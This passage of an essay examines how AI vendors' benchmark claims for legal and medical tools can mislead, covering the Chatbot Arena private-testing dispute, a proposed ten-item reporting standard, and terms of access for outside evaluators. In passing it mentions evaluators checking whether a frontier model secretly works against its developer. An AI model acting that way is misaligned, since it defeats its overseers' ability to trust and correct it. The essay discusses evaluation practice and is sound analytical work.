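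Definitions can make an even larger difference. In the later Michigan study of the first Epic model, changing which scores were counted changed the result by 25 points or more, which exceeds the gap between Epic's figures and the outsiders'. A vendor could therefore publish a much better figure than an independent tester without either making a mistake.

This doesn't rule out bias by the vendors. Bias in the antipsychotic trials also came from choices that a company could defend individually, such as a dose within the labeled range. A better sign of bias is whether the choices all favor the same side. Thomson Reuters' choices of metric, computing and competitors for its July table and product page mostly made its own model look better.

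### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A vendor can also test many versions of a product and publish only the best score. The clearest evidence of this in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks general language models, the kind that many professional tools run on. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena, which operates the site, uses the votes to calculate a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

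Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on two million Chatbot Arena contests and collected a sample of live ones from January to March 2025. They found that Meta was privately testing 27 unreleased variants just before it launched its Llama 4 models, and that Google had ten. Developers didn't have to release every variant, and the site published scores only for those they released.

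Identical models will get slightly different scores because different people vote on them. The researchers tested this by submitting two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other companies' models fell between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

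LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer may test as many models as the site can handle, that large companies submit more models because they make more, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It estimated that a developer who tested 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes would then gradually erase the advantage.

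The researchers' simulation is the weakest part of the paper. They say in one place that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50, although more variants should give a larger gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It also argues that they confused the luck of the votes with real differences between variants, and that picking a variant that really is better helps everyone.

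A rough calculation puts the effect of luck at about 20 points, between the two sides' figures. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about ten. The best of 27 identical models would on average score two standard errors, or about 20 points, above its true level. The error shrinks with more votes per model, which is consistent with LMArena's 11. Both figures are far below 100. But models ranked near the two copies were only three or four points apart, so a gain of 11 points could move a model up about three places.

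New votes remove the luck, as LMArena says, but not the other advantages of private testing. Every contest shows the developer what people ask, and Singh and colleagues found that training a model on such data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related benchmark, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this benchmark has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, while Singh and colleagues say its results match the Arena's very closely. In any case, a lawyer or doctor should be wary of a variant chosen because strangers liked its answers, since they may not have checked whether the answers were true.

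LMArena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants, and to label some scores "provisional" until 2,000 more people have voted. This partly answers Willison, a software blogger, who had complained that the site's first replies ignored the main problem, which was that companies could quietly drop their bad scores.

Vendors' own benchmarks have even less protection against selective reporting. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because the Arena makes its contests public. If a legal or medical vendor publishes only the best of many internal runs, outsiders can't count the others, and no new votes come in to correct the score.

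### What outside testers gain from their results

Outside testers have interests too. Finding that a famous product fails brings them headlines, citations and invitations, which they usually don't get for finding that it works as advertised. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the products researchers test match the vendor's claims. If researchers publish 90% of the unfavorable results and 45% of the favorable ones, two-thirds of the published results will be unfavorable. This bias is the reverse of the one Turner found, and no agency has a complete list of the independent tests either.

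There is some evidence against this worry. Wong and Karandeep Singh (not the Singh who is first author of the leaderboard paper) criticised Epic's first sepsis model and then published results that supported its second. METR published a second trial that undercut the headline result of its first. But these are only a few examples of good conduct, and they cannot include any confirmations that went unpublished.

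Some testers have products of their own. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard that its researchers criticised, and some of the Stanford researchers had helped build STARA, which came first in their test of fifty-state legal surveys. Both papers disclosed the connection, so readers can look for places where it might have affected the findings.

Testing firms that have customers among the vendors they rate, as Vals AI does, face pressure to be lenient. A firm that publishes harsh results may find it harder to recruit the next vendor, especially when vendors can refuse to take part. Overly generous ratings would damage the firm's reputation only if somebody noticed they were too generous.

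*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines organisations that hide some or all of how they test language models, such as Scale AI with its private leaderboards. Keeping the questions secret makes it less likely that models have trained on them, but customers have to trust the organisation's choice of questions and its grading.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug remains the same molecule for as long as a company sells it, so Turner's group could learn something useful about current medicines from trials in the 1980s, and Oostrom could compare trials years apart. Vendors can change an AI tool every month without telling customers, so an outsider who wants to know how much a vendor's interest affects a result would have to test the same version on the same tasks at nearly the same time. A withheld result also quickly becomes less useful, because if a vendor reveals a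 bad score two years late, the product it tested has probably been replaced.

Testing an AI tool also costs far less than testing a drug. Oostrom cites an average of $35 million for a late-stage drug trial, while Thomson Reuters runs more than 1,500 automatic tests of CoCounsel in a night. Low costs should help outsiders check claims, at least where contracts allow it and the answers don't need expert grading, but they also make it easy to repeat a test until the result is good. If a tool's true pass rate is 80% and its vendor tries it on 20 different sets of 100 tasks, the best of the 20 scores will be about 87% on average. To do the same, a drug company would have to recruit 20 groups of patients, and the FDA would have all 20 results.

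Drug trials can also be blinded. A placebo can keep patients from knowing whether they are taking the real medicine, but the doctors in the scribe trials always knew whether they had a scribe. Blinding was the one standard check on which company-funded drug trials did better than others, and it isn't available for measuring productivity.

Most importantly, no regulator collects the results that AI vendors don't publish. The Federal Trade Commission can demand evidence for an advertisement, but it usually investigates one company at a time, after the claim has appeared. The evidence behind the European CE mark for medical products is a partial exception, but the public can't see it. Without something like the FDA's files, nobody can compare published and unpublished results for legal assistants or AI scribes, as Turner did for drug trials, or know whether vendors have withheld one test in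 20 or most of them. The closest equivalent so far may be METR's access to Anthropic's records, which covered only the company's own use of AI.

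## Standards for testing tools and reporting the results

Buyers could judge AI vendors' test results more easily if vendors reported them in a standard form, as medical journals ask researchers to do for drug trials. The table proposes ten items for such a form. Each would have prevented or exposed a problem that has occurred with a real product.

| Item | What the vendor reports | What has gone wrong without it |
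|---|---|---|
| Version and date | The product version, the language model inside it and the day of the test | LexisNexis answered the Stanford audit by pointing to a newer version, with no figure for either |
| Task sample | Where the questions came from and how the testers chose them | Nobody outside Thomson Reuters could check whether its 90% came from typical questions |
| Definition of error | The written grading rules, with examples | "Hallucination-free" citations could link to real cases that didn't support the answer |
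| Refusals | Separate counts of right, wrong and unanswered questions | Ask Practical Law AI's 17% hallucination rate hid a 46% rate among its direct answers |
| Comparison | Results for people, or for the tool the buyer already has, on the same tasks | Thomson searched Westlaw while its rivals searched the open web |
| Interval | The number of cases and a 95% interval | Pieces advertised an error rate that would take about 300,000 clean checks to support |
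| Funding and ties | Who paid, who graded, and who does business with whom | Readers don't know which vendors in the Vals AI reports were its customers |
| Preregistration | The main measure and the analysis plan, filed before the test | Articles about gabapentin swapped the outcomes in the trial plans for others |
| Publication whatever the result | A commitment made before anyone sees a score | LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks after Vals AI had written its report |
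| Retest | A new result after each major update, next to the old one | CoCounsel's pass rates from October 2024 were still on a company page two years later |

A version number has to cover more than the language model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that better surrounding software could let a weaker model beat a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A legal tool's answers also depend on its search system and database, so a change to any of these should count as a major update. Even an unchanged product can get worse, because a legislature may amend a statute or a court may overrule a case, as *From Process to Evidence* notes.

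The best sample is a random draw from the questions customers ask, which only the vendor has. Thomson Reuters could have settled much of its argument with the Stanford researchers by letting an outsider draw 300 of them, remove the clients' names and grade the answers. The sample should also keep messy inputs, since a result on clean text is weak evidence of how a tool will handle a 500-page scanned record. Some questions will need added context so that each has only one correct answer, because Resaro found in its test of LawNet AI that a small change in the framing of a legal question can change the correct answer.

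The definition of an error should separate serious errors from trivial ones, which would address Dahn's objection to the Stanford grading. It should also include omissions. Graders can't spot omissions by reading the tool's answer alone, so lawyers need to write the reference answers before they see the tool's answers.

A comparison is useful only if the vendor reports it carefully. In its advice to buyers, Thomson Reuters writes that CoCounsel beat the lawyers in the Vals AI study by more than 10 points on each of its four tasks. That was its average lead across the tasks. CoCounsel led by about two points on data extraction and trailed the lawyers by two points on chronologies. A table with both sets of scores would have made the mistake obvious.

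Vendors need to preregister only the tests behind advertised figures, so preregistration can be practical even for a company that runs over a thousand tests a night. The vendor could run private tests as often as it liked, provided the registered test used new questions, on which a lucky score would probably not repeat. The public registry also lets outsiders know that the test exists, and without that nobody could hold the vendor to its promise to publish.

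The resulting report can be short. For example, using invented numbers, a vendor might say that it paid an outside firm to test version 3.2 of its product in September on 300 randomly drawn customer questions. The tool answered 240 correctly, got 33 wrong, nine of them seriously, and declined 27. Its error rate was 11%, with an interval from 8% to 15%, and lawyers without the tool got 9% of the same questions wrong. This report would be less effective as advertising than "above 95% accuracy", but more useful to a law firm.

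Vendors could reasonably worry that publishing the questions would let rivals train on them. The Stanford researchers dealt with this by withholding half of theirs. Testers can also keep all the questions secret for a time and still prove that they didn't change them. Before the test, they publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the question file. Changing one letter gives a different code, so when the testers release the questions a year later, anyone can check that they are the originals. The testers then have to replace the published questions with new ones.

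The standard shouldn't set a minimum sample size, because small vendors may fear that only large companies can afford to comply, and the interval already shows how uncertain a small test's result is. A start-up that tests 100 answers and finds five errors would report an error rate of 5%, with an interval from 2% to 11%. At 15 minutes per answer, the grading takes 25 hours. The start-up would have no grounds to claim that its tool is more accurate than a rival with a 4% error rate.

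### Medical checklists and Singapore's testing scheme

Medicine has used reporting checklists since the 1990s. CONSORT, the best known, lists what the report of a randomised trial should contain. The items in its 2010 version include the trial's registration number, its source of funding and the precision of each result. Three newer checklists deal with AI, and Singapore has a testing scheme for AI applications of all kinds.

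| Scheme | What it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials of AI in health care | 14 items on top of CONSORT's 25, including the version, how staff used the output, and an analysis of the tool's errors |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use of AI decision support with real patients | 17 items specific to AI, including safety problems, how people worked with the tool, and any changes to it during the study |
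| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Studies that develop or test prediction models | 27 items, including how and when the researchers determined the outcome, the sample size, intervals, funding and registration |
| Global AI Assurance Sandbox (Singapore) | Generative AI applications | A test by a specialist firm of the risks that matter most for that application |

The medical checklists already contain most of the ten items. If Epic had followed TRIPOD+AI for its first sepsis model, it would have had to explain how it identified and dated cases of sepsis, and readers could have seen why the AUC was so high. DECIDE-AI's item on changes during the study suits AI scribes, whose vendors may update them during a trial.

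But all three are checklists for people who write journal articles. They don't require anyone to write one, so a company that dislikes its result can stay silent without breaking a rule. They also don't require a new study when a tool is updated. An article can satisfy every item and still describe a badly designed study, although a careful reader will be able to tell.

Only journals enforce these standards, and many ask authors to submit a completed checklist with the manuscript. Compliance has been poor. *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana et al., 2022) examined 41 trials and found that none met every CONSORT-AI item. In 38 of them, the researchers had not analysed the tool's errors. Compliance may have improved since, because some of these trials predate the checklist. But an advertisement on a vendor's website doesn't go through a journal.

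Singapore's scheme does cover commercial products, because a testing firm works directly with the organisation that runs the tool. Together they choose which risks to test. But taking part is voluntary, and a published summary can leave out the scores, as Resaro's did for LawNet AI.

Buyers can also read too much into official approval. The New York courts' technology division approves AI tools for judges and court staff. According to *From Process to Evidence*, that approval means a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. A judge could easily assume that someone has checked an approved tool's legal research.

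Buyers are probably best placed to enforce a reporting standard. Trial registration became common in medicine after leading journals refused to publish unregistered trials, and hospitals and large law firms could likewise refuse to consider a product without a complete test report. Ontario could have done this for AI scribes, but its scoring gave accuracy almost no weight. Buyers should not rely on vendors' advice about what to ask. Thomson Reuters suggests that law firms ask about data security, data ownership and the legal expertise behind a product, but not about how often the product is wrong.

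A detailed report would also help regulators. The Federal Trade Commission already requires vendors to have evidence for their claims. But it is hard to say what would refute a claim like "dramatically reduces hallucinations". If a vendor writes that version 3.2 got 33 of 300 questions wrong, and its own records show 60 errors, the claim is false.

### Terms of access for outside testers

Even a complete report depends on the vendor's honesty, so outsiders should be able to test the product too. Legal publishers have given them little help. Companies that develop the most powerful general models have recently given outside evaluators much more access, but mainly to look for dangerous behaviour, such as a model secretly working against its developer.

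The terms of these evaluations vary widely. Companies could withdraw partway from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as vendors could from the Vals AI studies. METR sent the companies its draft but did not need their approval. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of that report.

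In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessors have. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information defined in advance by Anthropic, although EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

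Anthropic had a broader right over the assessment of its AI research that METR published three weeks later, and could redact anything that was not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers. METR could at least disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

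OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm a statement, Apollo can report that.

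OpenAI can also request delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The November terms disappointed many safety researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The four organisations also differ in how independently they work. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compared to contract work.

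Someone testing a legal assistant or an AI scribe needs far less access than this. An ordinary account, permission to send questions automatically, the exact version number and notice of updates would be enough. The tester sees only what a paying customer sees, so there is much less to redact. A vendor could fairly ask to remove customers' data and the details of security holes. But the tool's error rate is not a trade secret, since any rival can buy a subscription and count the errors.

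Automated queries carry one commercial risk, because a competitor could train its own model on thousands of answers. To address this, vendors could limit testers to a few thousand queries and forbid them to train on the answers, so LexisNexis's blanket ban on automated queries is broader than necessary.

Delaying publication also makes less sense for ordinary products. Immediate publication could do harm if evaluators have found a way to make a model help with an attack. But a finding that a research tool gets a sixth of its answers wrong is of little use to criminals, and lawyers who use the tool need to know it. A vendor should get perhaps two weeks to point out factual mistakes in the report, which would have been long enough for Thomson Reuters to object that the Stanford team was testing the wrong product. A longer delay would let the vendor release an update and dismiss the result as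 out of date.

In other respects, testers of ordinary products need stronger rights than safety evaluators have. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. A vendor of legal tools should have to accept any competent tester who declares their funding and ties. Otherwise it could turn down a tester it feared, as Thomson Reuters did. Vendors should commit to publication before the test starts and should not be able to withdraw after seeing the scores. Someone other than the vendor should settle disputes over redactions. Buyers could put these terms into their contracts and share the cost of testing, so that testers don't depend on vendors for money.

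Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's stated safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. A tester of professional tools could do the same by asking the vendor to restate its advertisement as a claim that a test could refute, and then running that test. If the vendor couldn't restate it that way, that would be useful for customers to know.

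### A buyer's own test

Outside testers will never cover every product and every kind of work, so some buyers will want to run their own test. American lawyers have a particular reason to, because the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on AI lets them check a tool's output less thoroughly if prior testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". A law firm choosing between two research tools could proceed as follows.

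1. Draw 200 questions at random from the firm's recent files. Lawyers who pick questions from memory will pick the interesting ones.
2. Remove client details, and have a lawyer update the answer in each file to current law. If either tool can search the firm's documents, hide the original memos from it.
3. Put every question to both tools on the same day, in a new conversation each time.
4. Give the answers to graders without saying which tool wrote them. Count refusals separately, mark each error as minor or serious, and have a second lawyer grade a quarter of the answers again.

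Suppose the first tool gets 34 of the 200 questions wrong (17%) and the second gets 20 wrong (10%). If the tools' errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.17 × 0.83/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the difference is 7 points, give or take about 7. The second tool is probably better, but the firm can't tell whether it is much better or hardly better at all.

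The firm can get a slightly more precise estimate by comparing the tools question by question, since both answered the same ones. Only questions that one tool gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If both tools fail on the same ten questions, the first fails alone on 24 others and the second on ten others. The margin of error then shrinks from about 6.7 points to 5.6, and the interval runs from about 1 point to 13.

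The right interval for comparing the two tools is the one for the difference between them. Their separate intervals can mislead because they overlap, at 12% to 23% for the first tool and 7% to 15% for the second, and people often conclude from this that the difference could be chance. However, a test of this size is not very sensitive. If the true gap is 7 points and the tools' errors are unrelated, a test with 200 questions would produce an interval for the difference that excludes zero only about half the time. Halving the margin of error would take about 800 questions.

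The main objection to this testing is the time it takes. Grading 400 answers at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, and updating 200 reference answers at half an hour each takes another 100. A firm can save time by starting with 50 questions. If a tool gets 20 of them wrong, its error rate is at least about 28%, and the firm can drop it without more testing. Ten small firms in the same field could also contribute 20 questions each and share the 200 hours, if their contracts let them pool the results. This would suit firms that do similar work, because an average across tax and family law questions might not reflect the tool's accuracy in either area.

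*From Process to Evidence* objects that local testing falls to the people least able to do it, such as legal aid offices, which start from scratch each time. It proposes a portable test harness, software that runs a standard evaluation on an organisation's own documents and records the settings and version. This would help with steps 3 and 4, though someone would still have to write the correct answers. Confidential files could stay on the firm's own computers if the AI tool also ran there.

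The firm can reuse its questions to retest the tool after an update, which costs much less than the first test. It needs to regrade only the answers that changed, unless the law has changed. But the vendor has now seen all the questions, so the firm should add some new ones each time and compare the error rates on old and new. If the error rate falls only on the old questions, the tool probably hasn't become more accurate overall.

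An error rate has to be low enough for the task. A lawyer might accept 10% for an exploratory memo that a colleague will check, but not for a brief that will be filed in court. The firm should set these limits before it sees the scores, or it will be tempted to choose limits that its favourite tool meets.

### Calculating the net time saved

Accuracy matters to productivity because someone has to find and repair the errors. *From Process to Evidence* cites a 2026 survey in which 83% of legal leaders at companies could not measure whether their AI spending was working. They could start with a simple formula:

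net time saved = *U* − *P* − *C* − *eR*

Here *U* is the time the task takes without the tool, *P* is the time spent on prompting (writing the request and waiting for the answer), and *C* is the time spent checking the answer. The chance that the check finds an error is *e*, and *R* is the time needed to fix an error.

A research memo might take a lawyer 120 minutes unaided. With the first tool, the lawyer spends 10 minutes prompting and 60 checking, and has a 17% chance of needing 90 minutes for repairs. The expected repair time is 0.17 × 90, or about 15 minutes, so the net saving is 120 − 10 − 60 − 15, or about 35 minutes (29%). A vendor that left out checking and repairs could advertise a saving of 110 minutes, or 92%.

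With the second tool's 10% error rate, the saving is 41 minutes. The accuracy gap between the tools, which took 200 questions to find, changes the saving by only about six minutes per memo. Shortening the check by ten minutes would make a bigger difference, for example by having the tool show the exact passage behind each statement. In this example the tool would save time until 56% of its answers needed repair, so a firm can measure a real time saving from a tool that is often wrong.

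The formula rewards careless checking. A lawyer who skips the check saves 110 minutes and sends out a wrong memo 17% of the time. To correct for this, the firm has to subtract the time lost to errors that reach a client. If each error takes ten hours of apologies and rework, skipping the check saves only 110 − 0.17 × 600, or 8 minutes, while a full check that catches nine errors in ten saves about 26 minutes. The ten hours are a guess, and the loss from a missed court deadline could be far greater.

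If different people do the prompting and the checking, the firm should also convert the minutes into money, because an hour of a partner's time may cost three times as much as an hour of a junior lawyer's. Partners review unaided memos too, so the firm should count only the extra review time as a cost of the tool.

Firms shouldn't ask lawyers to estimate these times, since the programmers in METR's study thought AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. Many law firms already record time in six-minute units for billing, so they can run a small trial with little extra work. Whenever a suitable task arrives, someone logs it and flips a coin to decide whether the lawyer may use the tool. Timing continues until a partner approves the work.

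If task times have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 60 minutes, a trial with 50 tasks in each group would measure a 35-minute saving to within about 24 minutes either way. Real task times often vary more, because a few matters take days. The log also has to include every suitable task, which METR could not ensure in its second trial.
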